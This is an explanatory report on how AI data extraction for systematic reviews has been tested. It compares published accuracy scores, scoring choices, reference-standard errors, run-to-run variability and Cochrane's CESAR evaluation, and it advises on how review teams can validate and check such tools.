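To measure the accuracy of AI extraction, researchers give an AI system study reports from which people have already extracted the data. They then compare its uncorrected answers with a reference standard, the set of values they treat as correct. Scores vary widely, even for the same model. In tests from 2026, GPT-5.2 got 85% of the items right on studies of knee surgery and 47% on papers about brain imaging. On papers from five fields, it scored 0.28 out of 1 on a stricter measure. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers asked for and how they marked the answers.

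### Tests of AI without human correction

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, built their system on 290 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia. Their reference standard was the data people had extracted for a published review of those trials. GPT-4o wrote the instructions from the review's protocol and extraction manual, then refined them on a few trials with known answers.

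GPT-4o's accuracy on the insomnia trials was about 72%. The team tested at most five trials in each of ten rounds, so this figure is based on at most 50 of the 290 trials. The paper's other main result is from five trials published later, on which a newer model, o3, was 75.3% accurate and GPT-4o was 61.6% accurate. o3 was more accurate on text items, such as the country or the definition of an outcome (81.7%), than on numbers (74.2%). It gave a wrong value for about 19% of the items it should have extracted and missed another 6.5%.

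GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better in the test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, which used studies of repeat knee surgery in children. Two medical students extracted the data separately and agreed on a final version, which a surgical resident checked. The resident then marked the models' answers, knowing they came from AI. An answer was fully correct only if it was complete, so a mean and standard deviation without the range counted as partly correct.

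Of the 384 items, GPT-5.2 got 328 fully right and Gemini 3 Pro got 326, about 85% each. The paper's headline figure is 95.1%, the share of items that at least one model got fully right. But the counts in its table add up to 339 items, or 88.3%, and so do its results for the six groups. A review team couldn't count on even 88.3% accuracy, because someone still has to work out which model is right when they differ.

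Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI*, set a harder task. Four models extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers about AI systems that analyse brain scans. Three reviewers had agreed on the reference answers for an earlier review, and two reviewers rechecked them for this test. A model's answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from some standard abbreviations and number formats.

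Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best overall, with 56.4% of its answers right, and GPT-5.2 did worst, with 46.5%. Accuracy was 89% to 93% for simple fields, such as publication year and study design, and 47% to 63% for fields that needed a little interpretation. For complex fields, such as sample size and type of validation, accuracy was 3% to 16%.

The test was unusually hard on the models because the researchers turned off the reasoning modes, supplied plain text without images of the tables and figures, and counted different wording as an error. All four models scored 0% on each paper's main performance result because of mismatches such as giving a decimal where the reference had a percentage. Judged by meaning, 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. Correcting the scoring of this one item would raise the best model's score on the complex fields from 15.5% to about 29%. The models were also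 marked wrong on the journal name in at least two-thirds of the papers, probably because of wording again.

An independent study, *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), compared Elicit with a human reviewer on seven items from each of 20 medical trials. Elicit's answer matched the reviewer's in 20.7% of cases, contained more in 29.3%, matched only partly in 45.7% and deviated in 4.3%. For treatment effects, which a meta-analysis needs, 95% of the answers matched only partly.

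*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* covers 36 studies behind a Japanese guideline on sepsis. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each extracted the same data in three separate sessions. The share of answers without an error was 82% to 92% for background information, such as the study's design and patients, but 28% to 81% for outcomes such as deaths. Telling the models to think step by step made little difference. Asking them to find problems in their first answer and improve it also made little difference, except that it raised Gemini's share of error-free answers on outcomes from 28% to 63%. Both of those figures are very uncertain because there were so few studies.

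The August 2026 preprint *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer) tested seven much newer models on 18 laboratory papers about how strongly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. The models had to extract the binding strength and the conditions of each experiment, such as the temperature. With instructions from an expert, GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%. Every model did worse when it wrote its own instructions, and GPT-5.5 fell to about 90%.

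### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference in reported accuracy comes from which items the researchers chose to extract. Challener and O’Horo (2026), in *Comment on “Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System”*, criticise a study by Ishikane and colleagues that described its extraction as 100% accurate. The system read only the first 10,000 characters of each article and filled in seven fields, such as the theme, time and place. All seven could be filled in from the abstract, and none was an effect estimate or a number of patients.

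The same gap between easy and hard items appears outside medicine. In *SciLitBench* (2026), models got the publication year right 97% of the time, but their lists of computational approaches had an average overlap of only 0.37 with the reference lists. Overlap is the number of entries the two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across them, so a model that gives both correct approaches and two extra ones scores 0.5. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports higher accuracy for fields with one permitted choice than for those with several.

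The treatment of omissions can change a score just as much. Suppose a form has 150 items, and the trial reports contain 100 of them. An AI system supplies 60 of those 100 values, 54 of them correctly. It also supplies five values that the reports don't contain and leaves the other 45 blank, as it should. There are at least three ways to score this:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of the required items that it extracted correctly | 54 / 100 | 54% |
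| Positive predictive value, or precision: share of the supplied values that are correct | 54 / 65 | 83% |
| Accuracy, with correct blanks included | (54 + 45) / 150 | 66% |

A developer could truthfully advertise a score of 83% for a system that found barely half the data. The models that Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested also left out many statistical results, though most of the ones they supplied were correct.

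Kataoka and colleagues' results show that accuracy can depend heavily on how many items should stay blank. They asked GPT-4o for four items at a time, then asked again about any it had left blank. This raised accuracy from 84.4% to 96.3% on ten psoriasis trials but cut it from 72.3% to 54.9% on the insomnia trials. Few items were missing from the psoriasis trials, so asking again mostly recovered real values. Many were missing from the insomnia trials, and GPT-4o filled in 97% of the items it should have left blank.

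Researchers also disagree about how to treat a partly correct answer. Elicit's score in the test by Bianchi and colleagues is 50% if partly equal answers count as wrong and 96% if they count as right. In the sepsis test, a background answer counted as free of errors if it contained about 80% of the information, while a death count had to be exactly right. Some of the accuracy gap between background and outcome answers therefore comes from the marking. Even with written criteria, the two people marking the outcome answers agreed on whether there was an error only 76% to 87% of the time, depending on the model.

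The reference standard can be wrong too. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two trained evaluators labelled articles independently and an expert settled their disagreements. The researchers still had to correct about a third of the data-sharing labels they audited, mostly because people had understood the definition differently. Romanov and colleagues found a wrong conversion factor and a wrong temperature in their reference standard after nearly all the models disagreed with it. In the insomnia test, some reference values came from correspondence with the trials' authors, so no system could have found them in the reports.

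Nearly all these scores also measure accuracy one item at a time. A meta-analysis of blood pressure needs six numbers from each trial, and one error can distort the result. If each number had a 90% chance of being right and the errors were unrelated, all six would be right in 53% of trials. Errors tend to cluster in difficult reports, so the true share would be higher, but a team can't calculate that share from the average accuracy.

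Some comparisons between studies are unfair. Sulaimanov and colleagues compared their scores with an accuracy of 91% from an earlier study, but people had verified the AI's answers in that study.

### How far the studies lag behind the models

By the time a study appears, the models it tested are often obsolete. The sepsis researchers ran their extractions in May and June 2024 and published the results in April 2026. *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), published in July 2026, compared four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the registry records of 67 brain stimulation trials. Sulaimanov and colleagues, however, published within four months of running their test. No accuracy test of a model released in the second half of 2026 seems to have appeared yet.

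The lag matters because newer models can be much better, so low scores for models from 2024 are poor evidence of what current models can do. On the same five insomnia trials, o3 scored almost 14 percentage points higher than GPT-4o. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek V3.2.

Tests of older models can still be relevant to a published review, because reviewers don't always use current models. *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)* came out in November 2026 but used a Claude model from May 2025 to extract the data. Anyone judging a review should look for a test of the model the reviewers used.

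### Missed items and invented values

In the sepsis test, missed items made up 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome data, depending on the model. Outcomes are easy to miss because a trial report may spread them over the text, several tables and a supplement.

Some models rarely omit data. In the neuroimaging test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly answered "not reported" only 26 times in about 2,000 answers, and GPT-5.2 did so 101 times. Nearly all of Claude's errors were wrong values, although strict marking of wording inflates that number. A model that seldom answers "not reported" will miss fewer values, but it may also supply values that the report doesn't contain. Which error is worse depends on how the data are handled afterwards. A person can search the report for a missing value, but a wrong one may go straight into the meta-analysis.

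AI tools invent values less often than people tend to think. In the sepsis test, invented values accounted for 4% to 10% of the errors in outcome data. Lagisz and colleagues noticed that Elicit sometimes reported a conflict-of-interest statement in papers that had none. They also cite a study by Helms Andersen and colleagues in which Elicit gave a value that wasn't in the article, or misrepresented one that was, in five of 180 cases.

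### The right number in the wrong place

A model can copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong arm, outcome, time point or group of patients, as happened with the hospital deaths in SELECT2. In the orthopaedic test, the models often recorded details of a child's first operation under the repeat operation, or the reverse. Models make similar mistakes with sample sizes because a paper may give separate numbers for the people recruited, the people analysed and each subgroup. In the neuroimaging test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose the right sample size in 57% of papers and GPT-5.2 in only 4%.

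Tan and D'Souza (2026) studied these errors in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*. They call keeping related facts together "binding". They used 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, that reported statistical associations, such as the one between children's body measurements and short-sightedness. One expert prepared the reference standard. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model, then answered questions that required linking progressively more facts.

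Tan and D'Souza scored the answers with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. When the models received one paper at a time, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.50 and Qwen3-VL averaged 0.62 on single facts about a study's setting, such as its country or sample size. Both averaged 0.22 when they had to link facts about the variables, methods and results, and 0.00 when they had to extract a full record with the predictor, outcome, statistical method, conditions and effect size.

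They describe three kinds of binding error:

- **Reversed roles.** In 15.5% of the wrong answers to questions about pairs of variables, the model had swapped the predictor and the outcome. For example, it might record short-sightedness as the predictor of body weight. A correlation is the same in both directions, but a regression slope isn't. In a trial, swapping the treatment and control arms would make a helpful drug look harmful.
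- **Mixed analyses.** In 21.6% of the wrong answers to the questions that also asked for a method or effect size, the model had found a real pair of variables but attached it to the wrong analysis. This was most common when a paper used the same variables in several tables.
- **Dropped results.** The models found 45% of the full records in papers with one to five results, but only 32% in papers with more than 30.

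The last figures contradict the F1 of 0.00 for the same task. Models that found about a third of the records could have an F1 that rounds to zero only if they also produced hundreds of wrong records for each right one, and the paper reports far too few wrong answers for that. The reported text length is also odd. All the papers from one field, nine to eleven of them, came to about 20,000 tokens, which is the length of one or two full articles. Either this figure is a mistake or the models received much less than the full text.

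### Whether newer models still make binding errors

The near-zero result doesn't seem to apply to extraction in general, even for GPT-5.2, which got 85% of the items fully right in the orthopaedic test, including many specific to one operation or outcome. In that test, the form listed each item in advance, and the researchers set the model to reason at length. Tan and D'Souza asked for every association in a paper, which is much harder and isn't what most meta-analyses of trials need.

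Newer models still extract numbers more accurately than context. In the test by Romanov and colleagues, the three leading models got 97% of the binding strengths right on average, and the other four got 93%. But across all seven models, only 80.7% of the answers correctly identified which preparation of the protein had been measured. The models also returned about two to four extra results for every one that was wanted. Most of these were real results from the article that didn't answer the question, so someone would have to sort through them.

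In the master's thesis *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers*, Gulikers (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3.1 models on 965 numbers from 56 papers on learning with social robots. The numbers included means and standard deviations from before and after each intervention. In 17 of the papers, the models repeatedly picked the wrong experimental condition. They did better when Gulikers named the condition in advance and asked only for its values.

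So the weakness has persisted in newer models, but it is much milder than it appears from Tan and D'Souza's scores. Reviewers can reduce it by naming the exact result they want and giving the model one report at a time. When Tan and D'Souza supplied all the papers from a field together, the overall F1 fell from 0.35 to 0.18 for Qwen3-VL and from 0.28 to 0.24 for GPT-5.2.

### Misread figures and scans

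Gulikers found that papers that reported their results mainly in figures were the hardest for the models. A model can misjudge a height against the axis, read the wrong line, or take an error bar for a standard error when it shows a standard deviation.

Converting scanned articles to text can also introduce errors. Two of the older papers in the test by Romanov and colleagues existed only as images, and the conversion software corrupted their exponents. If 10⁶ becomes 106, for example, the result is wrong by a factor of almost 10,000. These two papers were among the three on which the models scored lowest. Average scores can also be misleading. On one of the three papers, Claude Opus 4.7 got nothing right, while Kimi K2.6, a weaker model overall, scored 94%.

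### Different answers on another run

An LLM usually chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so the same instruction and report can produce different values each time. In the sepsis test, answers were consistent across the three sessions for 76% to 91% of the background items but only 45% to 66% of the outcomes. The researchers used the models' ordinary websites and left two to six weeks between sessions, so some of the differences may come from changes the companies made in the meantime.

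Newer models are more consistent than older ones, but their answers still vary between runs. Romanov and colleagues ran every extraction five times. Across the seven models, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. For the three leading models, 87.7% were right in all five. Kimi K2.6 scored 95.2% in one run and about 80% in each of the others, so reporting only its best run would have badly overstated its accuracy.

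Romanov and colleagues recommend running the model at least five times and taking the majority answer. This helps most with models whose answers vary between runs. It raised Kimi's score from an average of 82.5% to 89.0%, but GPT-5.5's by only about one point. Voting can't correct the 4.4% of items that were wrong in every run.

Updates can change the answers too. Lagisz and colleagues first repeated their Elicit extractions from different user accounts, and 90% of the values matched. Accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% to 85.6%, as 19 right answers became wrong and ten wrong ones became right. In May 2025, Elicit made its "high accuracy" mode the default for all users, and the researchers repeated the extractions again. This time only 77% of the values matched the originals. Sixty right answers had become wrong and 26 wrong ones had become right, which lowered accuracy to 82.1%. The drop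 could be due to chance (P = 0.053), but there was no sign that the new default improved accuracy.

### Which errors a reader could notice

Many of these failures leave a believable number in the table. In the invented blood pressure trial, the correct 12-month mean for the drug arm is 136 mmHg (50 patients measured), compared with 138 mmHg in the placebo arm. The mistakes below all concern that result. The diastolic pressure and the means for patients who took their tablets are also invented.

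| Failure | What the AI enters | Could a reader of the table notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed item | "Not reported" | Yes, but it looks the same as a result the trial never reported |
| Wrong arm | 138 for both arms | Unlikely; it looks like a trial that found no effect |
| Wrong outcome | 84, the diastolic pressure | Yes, if the other trials have means near 140 |
| Wrong time point | 133, from 6 months | No |
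| Wrong population | 134, from patients who took their tablets | Only if the number of patients is also lower than expected |
| Reversed roles | 138 for the drug and 136 for placebo | Perhaps, if every other trial favours the drug |
| Invented value | A standard deviation of 15, which the report doesn't give | No, because 15 is a normal value for blood pressure |
| Misread figure | 126 or 134, read from a graph | The first looks low; the second looks normal |
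| Different answer on another run | 136 in one run and 133 in the next | Only if the team keeps both runs and compares them |

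## Testing a tool before relying on it

Published scores depend so heavily on the items, the model and the marking that a review team can't assume a tool will do as well on its own trials. The team can find out in four steps:

1. Read the public evidence about the tool, and drop the tool if that evidence is weak.
2. Write into the protocol what scores the tool must reach and what happens if it falls short.
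3. Run the tool on a random sample of trials from the review and score its answers.
4. Apply the limits.

Flemyng advises teams to set their limits for acceptable performance before they test a tool. Otherwise, a team that measures a sensitivity of 91% could easily decide afterwards that 90% was enough.

### Five questions about a tool

RAISE 3, the guidance paper on choosing tools, contains a checklist called the responsible handover framework. It has five questions, which Flemyng and Lenkewitz break down further:

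| Question | What to find out |
|---|---|
| What is the tool for? | Does its purpose match the task and the type of review? How much human checking does it assume? Which model version and instructions does it use? |
| Where did the training and test data come from? | Does the developer disclose them? Do they resemble the trials in this review? Did the developer keep the test data separate? |
| Has anyone validated it, and does it perform well enough? | Could someone else repeat the validation? Do the measures suit the task? Could performance change over time? |
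| Can the team use it? | Does the team have the skills? What do training, support and the tool itself cost? |
| Are the terms and documentation acceptable? | Can the developer train on uploaded articles? Does the tool comply with copyright and data protection law? Who has a financial interest? |

A review platform may contain one AI system for screening and another for extraction. Cochrane points out that RAISE 3 requires assessing each separately, so good screening results can't be used as evidence for the extraction feature.

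Even the model version can be hard to identify. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes*, a review of 15 studies, used Elicit for first-draft extraction. Elicit chose among several GPT-4 and Claude models, and the reviewers had no control over the choice, so they could hardly have matched a published test to the model that processed their articles.

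Flemyng lists warning signs that may justify rejecting a tool. Some concern the evidence: nobody has published a validation in a relevant setting, other people couldn't repeat a validation, or the claims rest only on weak methods or the developer's own studies. Others are practical, such as terms that let the company train on uploaded content with no way to opt out, a breach of legal or policy requirements, outputs that nobody can audit, or a developer who doesn't answer questions. Some developers published missing information after Cochrane contacted them, so it is worth asking.

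Evidence from the developer alone is a warning sign because the developer chooses the items, the trials and the scoring. Elicit reported that its tool was 13% to 26% more accurate than trained research staff, but Bianchi and colleagues note that the figures came from the company's own data. In their independent test, Elicit's answers matched the human reviewer's only about a fifth of the time. The two tests measured different things, so this doesn't prove the company's figures wrong, but it shows that they were a poor guide to the tool's performance on other trials.

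Developers sometimes publish unfavourable results too. Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* explains that the company withheld a screening feature that found 98% of relevant studies on average, because it found as few as 66% in some reviews. A team can't tell from the average whether the feature would do that badly on its own review.

### When the answers may be in the training data

Many tests use published reviews as the reference standard. A model trained on one of those reviews could give the right number of deaths in a trial without finding it in the trial report, then do worse on a trial that nobody has reviewed yet. This problem is called data contamination or leakage.

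*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, by authors from Pfizer and Elicit, took its reference data for searching, screening and extraction from open-access Cochrane reviews. The evidence therefore comes from a developer, and the models tested may have seen those reviews in training. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, which used published Cochrane judgements on 29 trials, acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish a model's memory from fresh reasoning.

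Nobody seems to know how much contamination inflates extraction scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately added three copies of six general tests, mostly in mathematics and science, to a small model's training material. The model scored 53.3% on those tests, compared with 42.5% when trained without the copies. The effect on extraction is probably smaller, since a review's data table might appear only once in a vast amount of training text.

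Shafqat, Patterson and Liss (2026), in *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework*, tested four AI systems on documents about AI and work. They compared scores on items from before and after the models' training ended, and found no sign that the earlier items had inflated scores. However, the check covered only news items, and the researchers had made their own answer key, so it didn't test whether models remember published answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* argues that memory wasn't the main driver of its scores, partly because the models did worst on fields that required judgement. But one would expect the same result if memory had helped with the easy fields.

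It is safest to test the tool on data that nobody has published. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which covers AI screening, recommends prospective studies for this reason. The team can use trials from its own unfinished review, but if that review is an update, it should use only the newly found trials. The team can also change a number in a copy of a trial report, say from 42 deaths to 47. If the tool still returns 42, it isn't relying on the report.

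A team can create a similar problem by refining its instructions on the same trials it uses for the final test. The instructions Lagisz and colleagues wrote for Elicit, for instance, did worse on new articles than on those used to develop them. Thomas and Hair recommend using separate sets for refining and testing. Metzendorf and Callaghan (2026) present DEET, an open-source toolkit that separates development from the final evaluation.

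### Building a better reference standard

One person's extraction is a poor reference standard because that person may be wrong as often as the tool. A better procedure is:

1. Two people extract the sample independently, without seeing the AI's answers, and a third settles their differences.
2. The team lists every value on which the AI and this agreed version differ.
3. An adjudicator who did none of the extraction checks those values against the trial report, and may accept either answer, both or neither.
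4. The adjudicator also checks a random sample of the values on which the AI and the people agree.

The last step is easy to leave out. Suppose the sample has 1,000 values. The AI gets 80 wrong and the people get 50 wrong, including ten where both give the same wrong answer. The AI's true accuracy is 92%. It differs from the uncorrected human version on 110 values, 70 where the AI is wrong and 40 where the people are, so it scores 89%, which is too low. If the adjudicator corrects the human version only on those 110 values, the AI scores 93%, which is too high because the ten shared errors still count as correct.

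*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from DESTinY, a research consortium that includes Cochrane, simulates testing an AI against yes-or-no human labels that contain errors. The AI's true sensitivity was 77%, but it scored 63% against the original labels and 80% after another person rechecked the disagreements. The simulation had just 100 records, so chance could account for the extra three points, but rechecking only the disagreements biases the score upward whatever the sample size.

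Rechecking disagreements between LLMs and human reviewers can reveal many human errors. In *Beyond human gold standards*, two reviewers and an adjudicator had judged whether each of 1,020 abstracts described a drug trial and recorded how many patients it randomised. The researchers rechecked cases where at least four LLMs agreed on a different answer. They changed 38 of 88 classifications and 18 of 45 patient numbers in favour of the LLMs. Based on these corrections, the original human answers were 96.3% accurate for classification and 98.3% for patient numbers. Both figures are probably slightly too high, since the researchers didn't recheck cases where people and LLMs agreed.

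The adjudicator should not know which answer came from the AI, because hoping the tool will save work, or being sceptical of it, may bias their judgement. Shafqat and colleagues removed the systems' names and shuffled the outputs before two experts scored them, but in the knee surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, the resident knew that the answers came from AI. For extraction, the team should label the two answers A and B, show them in random order, and remove quotations or formatting that would identify the AI. It should also hide the pooled result, so that the adjudicator isn't influenced by whether an error makes the treatment look more effective.

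### Four scores for one output

Suppose the sample has 20 trials and ten data items per trial. The reports contain 150 of the 200 values. The tool copies 147 of those correctly, gets one wrong and misses two. It also enters something for 12 of the 50 values that the reports don't give, and leaves the other 38 blank.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (147 + 38) / 200 | 92.5% |
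| Sensitivity | 147 / 150 | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 147 / (147 + 1 + 12) | 92% |
| Major-error proportion | 8 / 200 | 4% |

The eight major errors are zeros that the tool entered for serious harms the trials never reported. They could make a dangerous drug look safe, but they don't lower sensitivity. If the tool had invented eight funding sources instead, the first three scores would be the same but the major-error proportion could be zero, a difference that a team reporting only sensitivity would miss.

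Stewart-Evans and colleagues found the opposite in their planning policy review, with a positive predictive value above 90% but a sensitivity below 25%.

Someone has to grade the errors before counting the major ones. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner defines the three grades used in Cochrane's CESAR study. The two grades below major are moderate errors, which don't lead to a wrong conclusion, and inconsequential differences, which most likely wouldn't affect the interpretation. In the invented blood pressure trial, entering the standard error of 1.41 as the standard deviation would be major, entering 49 patients instead of 50 would probably be moderate, and entering 136.0 instead of 136 would be inconsequential.

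The rate of disagreement also depends on whether it is counted by study or by field. In the ketogenic diet review, Elicit's extraction differed from the reviewers' in three of 15 studies (20%), but in only about 0.9% of individual fields.

### How many values to check

A clean result on a small sample proves little. If 2% of a tool's values contain a major error, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n values is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 149:

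- 0.98¹⁴⁸ = 0.0503
- 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.0493

If a team checks 149 values and finds no major error, the one-sided 95% upper limit for the error rate is 2%. If it finds one major error, it needs to check 236 values in total to reach the same limit.

Errors within a trial are rarely independent, however, because one confusing table can spoil several values. The intraclass correlation measures this clustering. It is 0 if errors are no more alike within trials than between them, and 1 if each trial's values are either all right or all wrong. The required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

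- design effect = 1 + (values per trial − 1) × intraclass correlation
- with ten values per trial and a correlation of 0.1: 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9
- values needed = 149 × 1.9 = 283

That means 29 trials with no major errors. This assumes a correlation of 0.1, so a team that expects more clustering needs more trials. Adding trials helps more than taking more values from each trial.

Many reviews don't have 29 trials to spare. If a tool makes no errors on ten values from each of ten trials, the upper limit on its error rate is still about 5.5% after allowing for clustering. In a small review, reviewers should therefore skip the validation and verify every value themselves. Validation is more worthwhile for a review of 200 trials, or for a living review that will keep using the tool, provided the developer doesn't change the model.

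### How good is good enough?

Cochrane said there was no consensus on how correct reviews should be with current best practice, with or without AI, when it announced its 2025 survey on the subject. The survey was open to anyone interested in evidence synthesis and AI from 3 June to 2 July 2025, and 92 people responded.

Besides the 95% for data extraction, Flemyng reports typical answers of 90% for risk of bias and 85% to 92.5% for sensitivity in screening. Searching was the only task for which the results also include a standard for people alone. Respondents wanted slightly higher sensitivity with AI (90% to 95%) than from people alone (85% to 95%). For searching and screening, they expected more of systematic reviews than of other types of review.

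These figures are a weak basis for a standard. The respondents volunteered, and some were confused about the measures or the survey's terms for high and low confidence in a result. They also stated what they wanted without measuring how much harm an error rate of 5% or 10% would do.

### How CESAR tests tools

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) uses these expectations anyway, because a trial needs limits. Its design follows the adaptive platform trials that tested several COVID-19 treatments against one control group. Researchers in those trials could drop a failing treatment or add a new one without starting again, and CESAR does the same with AI tools. Its control is the traditional method, in which two trained researchers complete each step independently.

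The study covers abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Researchers allocate the tools by block randomisation and compare human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work. Besides accuracy, they measure:

- stability, by running each fully automated task ten times in one day;
- the total time from starting a task to a verified result;
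- usability, with a standard questionnaire and open questions;
- the effect of errors on meta-analyses and certainty ratings.

The last outcome is the most valuable. Gartlehner writes in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that nobody has yet quantified the risk of AI changing a review's findings. Xu and colleagues examined the similar risk from human errors by correcting published data and repeating the meta-analyses.

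Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers. Its staff kept the 18 tools that were ready, affordable and already evaluated in some form, and sent the nine with the highest scores to an advisory group of seven volunteers. Two tools dropped out because they had no public evaluation studies, and the volunteers ranked the other seven. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge came top, and the other five were kept in reserve. In Gartlehner's slides, Nested Knowledge has the highest score for alignment with RAISE (8 out of 10), but Laser AI has only 6, below four tools that weren't chosen. Other criteria clearly mattered a lot, including a preference for tools that do both screening and extraction. The selection relied on what developers submitted, and Cochrane stresses that it isn't an endorsement.

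Cochrane and the Wellcome Trust fund the study, and Cochrane paid the two developers a minimum contribution for taking part. Gartlehner, who leads the study, also works for RTI International, a research institute that bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He declares no personal relationship with either developer. Limits fixed in advance leave less room for financial interests to affect the result, but someone still has to decide which errors are major.

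Flemyng's June 2026 article gives these limits for stopping a tool:

| Measure | Stop if the measured value is | Stop if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, screening | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity, full-text screening | below 50% | below 60% |
| Sensitivity, extraction | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major errors, extraction | above 3% | above 2% |

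There are also usability limits of 57 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Gartlehner's slides from April 2026 give different extraction limits: 90% and 98% for sensitivity, and 3% and 2.5% for major errors. The June figures are more recent, but a team adopting the limits should take them from the protocol in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. According to the slides, the sensitivity limits come from the survey, in which three-quarters of respondents expected more than the lower limit and a quarter expected more than the higher one. The error limits come from an earlier study of AI-assisted extraction by Gartlehner's team.

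The second column works well for sensitivity. A tool that extracts 190 of 200 items correctly has a sensitivity of 95% and an upper limit just above 97%, so it stays in the study. If it extracts 950 of 1,000 correctly, the upper limit falls to about 96% and the tool is dropped. A tool with a sensitivity of exactly 95%, the level respondents typically wanted, will therefore fail once there are enough data.

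For major errors, both versions of the table also apply the limit to the upper end of the interval, which doesn't fit the stated reason. Flemyng writes that researchers should stop a tool if even the most optimistic estimate can't reach the target, and for an error rate that estimate is the lower end. Suppose a tool makes eight major errors in 500 values, or 1.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 3.1%. The upper-end rule would remove this tool even though the lower end is within the limit. It would also remove a tool that had made no major errors in 149 values, because the upper end of a two-sided interval is then about 2.4%. The column heading is probably wrong for this row.

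A team deciding whether to trust a tool without checking every value should nevertheless use the upper end of the estimated range for the error rate, because the team needs evidence that the rate is low. CESAR's limits are for deciding when to give up on a tool, and a tool can meet them simply because there are too few data to rule it out.

Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for later in the year. The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner works, lists 30 November 2026 as the project's end date. No interim or final results seem to have appeared by early December.

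### Should AI meet a higher standard than people?

In experiments, people using standard methods get about 15% of items wrong, so requiring 97% sensitivity from AI sets a much higher standard than reviewers usually meet. One argument for the higher standard is that AI errors can spread. Two reviewers who misread a table affect only their own review, but if a popular model misreads it, every review that uses the model and includes that trial may contain the same wrong number, and comparing the reviews won't expose it. *New Failure Modes, Old Standards* also argues that AI fails for different reasons from people, so checks designed for human reviewers may not catch its errors. A colleague can also explain why they chose a number more reliably than an LLM can.

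However, a standard that people can't meet may keep a worse method in use. CESAR's limits are fixed numbers, so a tool could fail them while making fewer errors than the review team it is meant to help. Rejecting that tool would leave more errors in the review and delay it. Human errors aren't always independent either, as the Chinese students showed when both partners made the same mistakes.

The case for a higher standard is strongest when AI works alone, because nobody will notice a shared error, and much weaker when a person verifies the output. RAISE 3 gives performance comparable to people's as an example of what a team could accept. The fairest test therefore compares the finished table from the team's usual method with one from AI plus whatever checking the team intends to do, using the same trials and scored the same way. If the usual method leaves 15% of items wrong and the AI-assisted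 method leaves 8%, with no more major errors, the team has little reason to prefer the usual method.

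## Having people check what the AI extracted

The accuracy of the finished table depends on the checker as well as the AI. Suppose an AI system extracts 400 values for a review of 20 trials and gets 7% of them wrong, which is 28 errors. A person then checks every value against the trial reports. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, about six remain. At 50%, 14 remain.

Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) tested a platform for AI-assisted extraction with three recent models, including GPT-5.5. They examined 1,003 disagreements between the AI's answers and published reviews, and judged about 300 to be AI errors. In 138 of these the AI had left something out, and in 160 it had used the wrong arm, time point, patient group or denominator.

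If the 28 errors split in the same proportions, 13 would be omissions and 15 would be wrong values. A checker who compares each entry with the trial report might catch 80% of the wrong values but only 20% of the omissions, because when a value is omitted there is no entry to compare. About three wrong values and ten omissions would remain, nearly as many errors as if the checker had caught only half of the 28.

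### Four ways to combine people and AI

| Arrangement | Errors it tends to catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI extracts and a person verifies | Misread numbers and invented values | Omissions, and real numbers that answer the wrong question |
| A person extracts and AI looks for mistakes | Possibly typing errors and results the person overlooked | Anything the AI also overlooks |
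| AI and a person extract independently | Most errors that only one of them makes, including omissions | Errors that both make |
| Two AI systems extract and a person settles differences | Random errors by one system | Omissions and misreadings that both systems share |

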